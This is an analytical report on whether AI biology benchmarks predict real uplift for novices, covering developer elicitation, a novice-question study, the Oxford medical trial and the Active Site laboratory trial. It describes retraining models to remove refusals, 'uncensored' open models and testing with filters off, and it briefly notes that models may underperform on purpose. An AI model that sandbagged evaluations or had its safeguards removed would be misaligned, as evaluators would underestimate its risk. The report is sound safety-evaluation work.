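A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability has to test the model at its best. If weak elicitation lowers the model's score by ten points, a score just below a threshold gives no reassurance. In a marginal-risk comparison, the developer also has to elicit the new model's abilities at least as thoroughly as those of the old models. Otherwise, the new model can look weaker just because less effort went into testing it.

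OpenAI tested gpt-oss by imitating a capable attacker, whom it assumed to have technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. Its researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology with access to a web browser. On one test with free-form answers, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained model outscored human experts. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. OpenAI did not retrain the other open models, so its comparison probably exaggerated how capable gpt-oss was relative to them, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model.

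Meta did less to raise its model's scores. It gave Code World Model six different sets of general instructions on some of the tests, and scores varied by no more than about five points. Leaving the instructions out worked about as well as anything, and better than asking the model to act as a panel of three experts. Meta did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for a model that anyone can download, since one expert can retrain it and publish the result for everyone else. OpenAI notes that such "uncensored" versions of many open models already exist. Code World Model refused none of the biology and chemistry questions, so removing its refusals would hardly have changed its scores, though further training in biology might have.

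Thinking Machines retrained Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found it still comparable to other open models. Reflection does not describe a similar version of Beam in its account of the biology and chemistry tests. Beam's high scores on the knowledge tests make poor elicitation less of a concern there than on the software tasks, where its scores were low and varied widely between attempts.

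Filters can hide a hosted model's abilities too. METR, which reviewed Nova Premier only for its ability to automate AI research, noticed that Amazon's filters had been active during some of the tests and recommended repeating them with the safeguards off. The same advice would apply to the biology prompts, because Nova Premier refused or deflected about a third of them, leaving the specialists no answers to judge in those cases. Models can also underperform on purpose, and then even a test without filters would understate their abilities.

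## Novices answering biology questions with AI help

Even when a developer tests a model at its best, the test shows only what the model can do alone. Someone who needed the model's help to cause harm would have to ask the right questions and recognise the useful replies, and might get much less out of it than its test results suggest. In a study published in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, compared novices who could use several models with novices who had only the internet. They also reported how the models did alone.

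### Eight sets of tasks

The novices had little or no experience with complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of tasks, several of which companies also use to test models. These included Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard questions from many academic fields, and Long-Form Virology, a six-part design task.

| Task set | Format | Tasks | Participants per task | Time limit per task |
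|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Multi-select | 60 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Multi-select | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Multi-select | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | One answer | 28 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Short written answers | 20 | 2 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | One answer | 18 | 1 | 4 hours |
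| ABC-Bench | Computer tasks | 3 | 15 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | Computer task | 1 | 15 | 13 hours |

Ten people from outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) answered the written questions over two months. Most had studied subjects such as English, psychology or film. They alternated between working with and without models from one task to the next, so the researchers could compare the same people in both conditions. Another 47 people, who had STEM backgrounds and could program, did the computer tasks. They usually did one task each, either with or without models.

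Participants with models could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others, and compare their answers. The rest could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries in the search results. Every half hour, everyone submitted a best guess and a confidence rating. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since their last guess.

### The gain over the internet

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet only, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval an odds ratio, which compares odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rather than accuracy:

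odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

Here *p*₁ is accuracy with models and *p*₀ is accuracy without them. If *p*₀ is 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives a *p*₁ of 18%, which fits the paper's adjusted figures of about 5% and just over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose to about three and a half times its level without models. The interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a *p*₁ between 12% and 27%.

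On VCT, participants scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% with only the internet. On the Human Pathogen test, they scored 41.3% and 10.4%. All-or-nothing marking magnifies these gaps. On questions with five statements, the two VCT scores would correspond to roughly 77% and 55% accuracy per statement, so the internet group did little better than chance. Participants with models also did better when the researchers gave partial credit, and on most task sets their scores kept rising during the session, while the other group's hardly changed.

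The comparison on VCT also favours the models, because SecureBio had dropped the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. The gain is real, but it would probably be smaller on the full range of questions an attacker might have.

Four of the task sets had expert baselines, and the novices with models beat three of them. They scored above the experts' 22.2% on VCT and 31.0% on the Human Pathogen test, but their 25.3% on the Molecular Biology test was below the experts' 32.5%. These three differences are all uncertain. With two participants per question, each condition had about 60 answers on VCT, so the novices' score has a standard error of almost six points, about the size of their lead. The Human Pathogen lead is ten points, with a standard error of nearly eight. The gaps between novices with and without models are much more certain, at more than three standard errors on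 both tests. The novices also had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. It is safer to conclude that novices with models did about as well as experts who had less time and no models.

Participants did no better with models on Long-Form Virology, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper and think this removed much of the models' advantage. *Deep Ignorance* left open whether a model helps a person who already has the right document. Models did not help here, but only about 15 people with technical backgrounds did this task. The researchers also had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for the last part because they had accidentally left out the matching instruction.

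The largest gap in the study was on one ABC-Bench task, where participants with models averaged 77.8% and those without averaged 16.7%. On another ABC-Bench task, everyone in both groups scored zero.

### Why models often did better alone

On most task sets, the best model working alone did better than the novices who had models to help them.

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
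| VCT | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3) |
| Molecular Biology | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

The figure for o3 is SecureBio's earlier result on the full VCT, and the others come from Zhang and colleagues. A simple formula shows where the difference can arise:

*A* = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *c*

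*A* is the score of people using a model, *r* is the chance that the model gives them the right answer, *a* is the chance that they accept it, and *c* is the chance that they find the right answer when the model hasn't given it. The model's standalone score measures only *r*, and only for questions asked exactly as they appear in the benchmark. It overestimates *A* when the number of right answers that users reject is greater than the number of the model's mistakes that they correct.

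Suppose that VCT participants got the right answer from a model 43.8% of the time, the rate at which o3 answered correctly on its own, and otherwise did no better than the internet group. Their score of 27.7% would then mean that they accepted only about 57% of the right answers they were given. The true share may have been higher if they sometimes prompted the model badly and so never got the right answer from it.

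Participants' notes suggest some reasons for the losses. About half expressed doubt about which model to believe, and 83% tried to verify what the models told them. Checking is normally sensible, but novices have little basis for overruling a model that is right much more often than they are. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The written-task participants also earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they may have tried less hard than people who wanted the answers for their own purposes.

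*ChatBench*, by Chang and colleagues, used school and college questions and found that whether people do better or worse than the chatbot alone depends on the model. People using GPT-4o, the stronger chatbot, were less accurate than GPT-4o alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. For the weaker chatbot, the shares were 39% and 44%. Users of a weaker model have more mistakes to correct and fewer right answers to miss.

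Many of those losses came from the questions people asked. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up wrong although GPT-4o alone always got the question right. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. Users often asked a related but different question, or left out information needed to solve the problem.

The two exceptions in the table are weaker than they look. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model was especially valuable on Humanity's Last Exam, but with 18 questions, a score of 27.8% is five right answers and the best model's 21.1% is about four. Some participants had also found the questions online. On the Human Pathogen test, the comparison is with the average model, not the best. Refusals lower that average, but a person with several models can ask another if one refuses.

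### From a better score to danger

Every outcome in the study was a score on a written or computer task. Scale AI notes in its summary that people would still have to translate their knowledge into action. A better score also doesn't necessarily mean a better chance of success. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's models helped biologists with doctorates write better laboratory protocols than colleagues who used only the internet, but every protocol contained an error that would have made it fail.

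Misplaced confidence makes such errors more serious. Participants with models who said they were completely sure were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% in the internet group. A confident mistake could waste weeks of work in a laboratory, though it loses only one mark on a test. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of cold war weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad.

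Another weakness is that just ten people produced the nearly 400 answers to the written questions, so the results depend heavily on a few individuals. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which probably made them better at using a model than most novices. Participants also knew which condition they were in, because no placebo for a chatbot exists. The rules allowed people to stop when they were making no progress, so someone who expected to fail without a model could give up early.

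A few participants discovered that the full LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam questions were online. The researchers stopped collecting answers to Humanity's Last Exam early and told participants not to look up LAB-Bench answers. People in both conditions could have found the answers, so their availability did not necessarily inflate the measured gain from using models.

The study's claim about safeguards needs more caution. A language model read the notes of participants with models and found no sign of difficulty in getting sensitive information in 89.6% of cases. The abstract describes these participants as reporting little difficulty, but the figure includes people who didn't mention the subject. The same method detected model refusals for 22% of participants in the condition without models, close to the 25% in the condition with them, which suggests that the method was unreliable. Most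 of the questions also concerned ordinary laboratory work, so the result doesn't show how the models would have responded to openly dangerous requests.

Zhang and colleagues give several reasons to take their main result seriously. Earlier trials of this kind sometimes had only eight to ten participants, less time and a single model, whereas a real attacker could consult several models for hours. Staff collecting the data could not see the answers to the private questions, or any results until the end. The study's platform logged participants' use of its models, and participants had little reason to cheat because they were paid by the hour. Zhang and colleagues conclude that expertise has historically been one of the main barriers to biological weapons, and that more people can now get past it.

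The first part of the researchers' case is convincing. Novices with models did better on seven of eight very different task sets, so weaknesses in the design are unlikely to explain all of the gain, though they could change its size. It is no longer plausible that beginners cannot get specialist answers out of a model. Whether this brings them closer to a weapon depends on steps that the study did not test, and the researchers call the move to a physical laboratory an urgent open question.

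### The Oxford medical trial

A much larger experiment in medicine shows more precisely at what stage people fail to benefit from a model's knowledge. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine they had an illness described in writing. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose among five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

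| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

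Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find where information was lost. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% of the time when they received the full description. People named a relevant condition about half as often as the chatbots mentioned one. In the formula, *r* fell by roughly a quarter, and *a* was at most about one half.

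In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Two other users described the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. The chatbot told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Users also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. Only 34% of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions users then listed.

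The researchers also tested the models on 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions, taken from medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

Replacing the users with a second language model that played the patient did not solve the problem. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their success in naming conditions was unrelated to that of real users. Chang and colleagues had more success when they trained a simulated user on real conversations from *ChatBench*. Its accuracy on new questions correlated with that of real users at about 0.64, which is useful but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

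### How far the medical results apply to misuse

Both kinds of loss could affect someone with a failed experiment, who would have to decide which observations to mention and then choose among several possible causes. The questions in Zhang and colleagues' study made it easier to decide what to mention, because experts had already written down the relevant details and participants could paste them into a chatbot. Novices might therefore gain less from models on their own problems than they did on these tests.

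The size of the loss in the Oxford trial is harder to apply to attackers. Its participants received £2.25 for considering two imaginary illnesses, while an attacker might spend months on a problem, compare models and learn from mistakes. The trial also used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues think newer models would score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better.

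The control groups also had different alternatives to the chatbot. Most people in the Oxford control group used a search engine or went to a trusted source such as the National Health Service website, which explains common illnesses in plain language. Zhang and colleagues' internet group had no comparable source for specialist virology. This difference may largely explain why models helped in one study and not in the other, and it suggests that their effect on misuse will depend on how well the public literature already explains each step.

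Assessing medical chatbots and assessing misuse risk require different statistics. A medical chatbot has to work for most of its users, so a poor average is a good reason not to deploy it. For misuse, the average novice matters less than the few who use a model unusually well. On written questions, anyone who always copied the best model's answer would match its standalone score, and people may learn to defer to models more as the models improve. A company that wants to rule out a danger should therefore assume that some users can get everything the model knows, even though the standalone score overestimates how well a typical novice would do.

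The assisted scores are also out of date, because participants used models from mid-2025 or earlier. According to Hindustan Times, later models working alone score 55% to 61% on VCT, up from o3's 43.8%, but the study cannot show how much using these models would raise novices' scores.

How much these written gains matter also depends on who does the physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial in a real laboratory, models did not significantly raise the share of novices who completed the work. But *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that neither study tested a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Success would then depend much less on the novice's hand skills and much more on the quality of the written plan.

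## Novices in a real laboratory with AI help

A novice who can pay trained staff or use an automated laboratory may need only a good plan. Other novices have to do the laboratory work themselves, and a written test can't show whether a model's advice is enough for them to succeed. To find out, the research non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. It published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

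The trial tests whether high benchmark scores mean practical help for beginners more directly than any study of written answers, because the researchers chose the models by their scores. They looked for the best performers on VCT, on LAB-Bench's protocol questions and on a benchmark about assembling DNA, and gave participants models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One was o3, which had outscored nearly all the virologists on VCT. If high scores did mean practical help, participants with these models should have completed more laboratory work than those without them.

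### Eight weeks without a teacher

People with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods could not take part. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject, so they started with more relevant background than the people who answered the written questions for Zhang and colleagues. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before a random draw put 77 of them in a group with AI models and the internet, and 76 in a group with the internet only. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions.

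The five tasks used harmless materials and modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring an amount of genetic material. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and pick materials from an inventory that included useless ones. They could not ask anyone for help. The staff who marked the results did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked requests probably explain little of the outcome.

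The tasks were easier than the real work in some ways, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to use the product of one task in the next. The tasks were also harder in some ways, because participants had a fixed deadline and could not study between sessions.

### Success rates with and without AI

The table combines figures from the paper and from Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

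| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

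Four people with AI and five with only the internet completed the core sequence. If the models made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a result at least this good about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). The trial therefore found no sign that models helped novices complete the whole sequence.

The clearest gain was in growing cells, though the P value of 0.059 was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 participants who attended almost every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, against 62.5% of those without, and the P value fell to 0.025. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. These results deserve some caution because the researchers tested only for improvement, which roughly halves the P value, and did not adjust for having tested several tasks.

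The researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers planned this analysis only after the success rates turned out low, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough to pool. For the core sequence, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio is 0.79, because the estimate also uses results from the single tasks.

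People with AI also got further within tasks they didn't finish. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task misses every step in it. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped people advance at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Much of the advantage came early, when participants had to work out an approach and find materials. With more time, some of the AI users who didn't finish might have done so, or they might have stayed stuck at the same later steps.

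### Too few successes

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. When planning this trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group, or about 14 and 31 people, would complete the core sequence. If that assumption was right, roughly 75 people in each group would give them a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

Success turned out to be much rarer. Participants had to complete all three core tasks, and in both groups more than 80% failed at cloning and more than 80% failed at virus production. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the AI group would have needed 13 successes, about two and a half times the internet group's rate, for a statistically significant result. The researchers calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a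 tripling. Failing to find an effect in this study is therefore weak evidence that AI help has no moderate effect.

Before the trial's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence with the internet alone and 27% with AI.

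The second figure was clearly too high, since four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 13%. But a rise from 12% to 27% is a 2.25-fold increase, and the trial's interval for that ratio extends to 2.62. The results therefore contradict the forecast success rate with AI, but not the forecast ratio. In absolute terms, the largest gain within the 95% range is about seven percentage points, or one extra success for every 14 or 15 people. Even a gain that small could matter a great deal if each success gave someone the means to cause mass harm.

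The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it. The superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain. Still, the people who knew the work best seem to have badly overestimated beginners, which is a reason for caution about evaluations that ask specialists to guess what a novice could do with a model's advice.

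Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the trial's results affected their estimates of the risk of harm. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage at 0.3%. Afterwards, the figure fell to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when forecasters were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. They therefore judged that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk compared with their first estimate. These figures are opinions and include accidents as well as attacks, but they at least provide an estimate of how much a laboratory result should change an assessment of danger.

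### How participants used the models

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so lack of interest doesn't explain the result. Their use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. Those who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, but this doesn't show that extra use is worthless, because the estimate was very imprecise and people who are struggling may ask more questions.

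The researchers report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can often judge a problem better from a photograph than from a beginner's description. The true share may be lower because the researchers could not count images sent to Anthropic's models.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that models were helping, while the internet group, which had no access to models, became more convinced that they would have helped.

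Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, thinks such trials may underestimate what models can contribute in practice (METR, 2026). A trial's result depends on both the model's ability and the participants' skill at using it, which many people learn slowly. Other developers may also need months to build useful tools around a new model. A determined attacker could benefit from more practice and from those tools, but would have to find a laboratory and materials, which participants received for free.

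### Wrong advice in the cloning task

Cloning was the only one of the five tasks on which the AI group did worse, and it was required to complete the core sequence of tasks. It was also the task where a model should have been able to help most before lab work began, because the planning could be done at a computer. Participants had the sequences of 17 pieces of DNA and had to work out which ones would combine into two target molecules, and by what method.

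Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. The original analysis had recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

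| People in the AI group | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 56 (assumed) | 33 |
| Used the right pieces and a workable method | 56 (assumed) | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 failed. By the original figures, 44 of these failures would be due to hands-on work and four to a wrong choice of materials. In the reanalysis, 31 of the 48 had chosen pieces or a method that could not have worked, and the other 17 failed despite a workable choice. Another 17 members of the AI group never requested materials.

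Much of this trouble seems to have come from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and the original researchers had noticed that they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Those rates come from the original coding, which the reanalysis found too generous.

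A wrong choice in the laboratory does not prove that a model recommended it, since some participants may have ignored good advice or left out information the model needed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from mid-2025 handled poor prompts much worse than models from 2026. The effects of prompting and model quality are hard to separate because a better model can make up for some of a user's mistakes.

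The reanalysis also changes the estimate of how hard the hands-on part was. Twelve people succeeded at that stage, which is a success rate of 21% if 56 people could have succeeded and 41% if only 29 could have. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit, because nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with the right pieces. People who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, and so better in the laboratory too. The reanalysis also counts only the last attempt, so some of the 31 may have started with the right pieces, failed because of poor technique and then switched to the wrong ones. With just 29 people, the 41% figure is also uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way.

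How much better advice would have helped depends on two unknown numbers:

extra successes = 31 × *f* × *h*

Here *f* is the share of those 31 people who would have made a workable choice with a better model's help, and *h* is their chance of then succeeding in the laboratory. If *f* were 100% and *h* were 41%, about 13 more people would have succeeded, raising the AI group's rate from 16% to about 32%. If *f* were 50% and *h* were 20%, three more would have succeeded, raising the rate to about 20%. The internet group's rate was 18%, so with better advice the AI group's lead could have been anywhere from trivial to large.

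Rodriguez and colleagues write that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that set participants back most, and that future trials could therefore find more uplift. Torres likewise told Hindustan Times that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. Both statements are about the quality of the models' advice. They make the trial a poor guide to what 2026 models can do for novices, but they don't show that novices would do better with the newer models.

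The reanalysis matters for knowledge tests because a computer test can measure skill at choosing pieces of DNA. The researchers had selected the models partly for their scores on questions about assembling DNA, yet those models still misled people. Part of the gap between benchmark and laboratory therefore lies in the first steps of the chain of inference, from a correct answer on a well-written question to correct advice for a confused beginner. Better written tests could close that part of the gap, but not the part that depends on hand skills.

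### How much of the barrier is tacit knowledge

Before the reanalysis, some readers thought the trial confirmed that tacit knowledge keeps biological weapons out of reach, while others attributed the result to the models' age. The disagreement predates the trial and is partly about what "tacit knowledge" covers.

*Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera's essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, makes the case that laboratory work is a high barrier for novices. Written instructions for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades, and the hard part is carrying them out. Biologists learn through repetition under someone more experienced, and come to notice problems that no protocol mentions. Even moving a small amount of liquid correctly can take students more than 50 attempts. Errors also build up over many steps, and a novice working alone may not know why an experiment failed. Olvera points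 to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had an estimated $1 billion and employed doctors and microbiologists, but harmed nobody when it tried to spread a biological agent from a rooftop. If carrying out the work is the main obstacle, AI helps novices less than we might expect from its test scores, at least until automated laboratories become common.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge that people often treat as one: expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, muscle memory, and knowledge that belongs to a team. They say simple manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, following a whole protocol takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no document describes takes years. They argue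 that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, which novices can learn from widely available training material.

Some of their evidence is weak. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual biological engineering competition. Most of those people had teachers, so their success is little evidence of what someone could learn alone. The claim about the simplest route is also hard for outsiders to check because the details that would support it are hazardous.

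The trial provides better evidence because its participants had no teacher. It supports Jia and colleagues on single skills. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells to the required standard, although the researchers had expected this task to depend heavily on mentoring. About four in five participants met the standard for measuring liquids, and those who met it using only the internet typically needed eight attempts, far fewer than 50. Even so, measuring liquids was hard enough at first that the researchers added a lower standard on the second day to let people move on.

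For longer work, the results look more like what Olvera describes. Only nine participants, about 6%, completed the three core tasks, and five of them did so without AI. Another 17 people failed at cloning even though their pieces and method could have worked. But eight weeks is short on the scale that Jia and colleagues propose, and the trial can't show whether those who didn't finish needed years of experience or another month of practice. The tasks were also shorter and less demanding than a whole attack. Righetti told Hindustan Times that the success of any novices should not be dismissed.

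If beginners can learn basic skills from videos, the barrier is lower than many people assume, but language models are not the reason. A model would help most where a novice lacks judgement, for example when an experiment fails for an unfamiliar reason. VCT is designed to measure the part of this judgement that can be written down. So even if Jia and colleagues are right about hand skills, a claim of danger based on a high score still needs evidence that beginners can use the model's advice.

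### SecureBio's ranking of evidence

SecureBio ranks evidence on AI and biological risk in four tiers, from the weakest to the most convincing:

1. theoretical arguments, including expert interviews and forecasts;
2. evaluations of a model on a computer, from multiple-choice exams to simulated research;
3. studies that measure uplift in a real laboratory;
4. actual attacks or near misses in which AI played a part.

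SecureBio's ranking of evidence has no separate tier for striking demonstrations, such as a single alarming conversation with a chatbot. It treats them as a way to present evidence that should come from elsewhere. It compares computer evaluations to test-tube studies in drug development, which are quicker and cheaper than clinical trials but less direct evidence of how a drug affects patients. SecureBio builds benchmarks itself, which makes its decision to rank them below laboratory trials somewhat more credible.

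Even the top tier would leave doubts, because investigators would have to establish after an attack whether the attacker could have succeeded without AI. SecureBio expects this to be especially hard if the attacker was already almost capable of the attack. Investigations of earlier biological attacks took years.

The ranking is sensible for comparing types of evidence, but a particular study can be worth less than its tier suggests. SecureBio warns that a small trial in a rented laboratory is hardly better than an anecdote, and that a poorly designed one may lead people to conclude there is no risk when the design could not have detected it. It considers the Active Site trial the only laboratory study so far that is large enough to count. Yet that trial had little power to detect a doubling in completed sequences, and the models it tested are now old. For a developer with a new model in late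 2026, a well-run evaluation of that model could be more informative than a trial of its predecessors from 2025, although the trial is more informative about how much to discount such an evaluation.

### Calibrating benchmarks against trials

SecureBio proposes using benchmarks and laboratory trials together to find "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that predict how much a model helps people in the laboratory. The analogy is to vaccine research, where scientists look for "correlates of protection", measurements such as antibody levels that predict whether a person will fall ill. Developers could then estimate uplift for each new model before release, at perhaps a tenth of the cost of a trial. Such correlates would supply the evidence that a threshold on a biology benchmark currently lacks.

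In its simplest form, the idea is to estimate the line

uplift = *a* + *b* × benchmark score

The benchmark is a useful guide if *b* is large and the results lie close to the line. If *b* is near zero, the benchmark measures something that makes no difference in the laboratory. The Active Site trial doesn't provide enough data to fit this line. Its participants chose freely among several models, all with high scores, and the paper compares them only with people who had no model, which gives a single point.

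Researchers would need to randomly assign groups of people to models with clearly different scores. Righetti writes for METR that adding another model is straightforward once a trial has its participants, because most costs are fixed. Detecting a difference between the models is harder. If 15% of novices completed the sequence with one model and 20% with a better one, a trial would need about 700 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the kind of one-sided test that Active Site used. For a single task with success rates of 55% and 69%, close to the results for growing cells, it would need about 150 per model. Calibration is therefore more realistic for single tasks and steps than for the whole sequence.

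Looking at individual steps also allows a more informative comparison with benchmark results. SecureBio suggests recording in detail how people use the models, then matching their failures and successes to benchmark questions on the same problem. If one model's advice caused a common mistake and another's helped participants avoid it, the second model should score higher on the matching questions. Where no existing benchmark covers an important failure, researchers could write one. This comparison requires full conversations, laboratory notebooks, results for every step and the same models' scores on matching questions.

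Active Site collected conversations, search histories and notebooks. In a first use of these records, the reanalysis of the cloning task identified a decision that spoiled many attempts and compared how older and newer models handle it. A commenter on SecureBio's article had suggested such an exercise and pointed out its main weakness. To infer more uplift from better answers, researchers have to assume that participants would have received the better answer, followed it and then succeeded in the laboratory, which only another trial can check.

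A calibrated benchmark could also go out of date. Developers might train models on similar questions, which would raise scores without improving the help people get. A benchmark that tracks uplift for novices might not track it for trained biologists, who ask better questions and catch more mistakes. The benefit may also not grow steadily as models improve. SecureBio notes that coding tools became widely useful quite suddenly once they were good enough, and says nobody can predict where such a jump might occur in biology.

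Righetti therefore recommends running laboratory trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that companies use in between. Trials look less expensive relative to benchmarks than SecureBio's general comparison suggests. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A benchmark is cheap to reuse, but most become too easy for models within months. The greater difficulty is finding people to run trials, since the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during it.

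The plan also assumes that a company can strengthen its safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than the benchmarks predicted. A developer of open models can't do that after release, so it would need the calibration beforehand. Righetti adds that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building and testing them takes months.

In the trial's first results, Active Site promised to repeat the experiment as models and users improve, and Hindustan Times then reported that a follow-up trial was scheduled for later in 2026. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote that future studies might find greater uplift. The forecasters did not expect a dramatic change. Once they knew the 2025 results, their median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these predictions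 before the reanalysis showed how many participants had worked with the wrong pieces of DNA.

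## Cybersecurity: knowledge questions compared with carrying out the task

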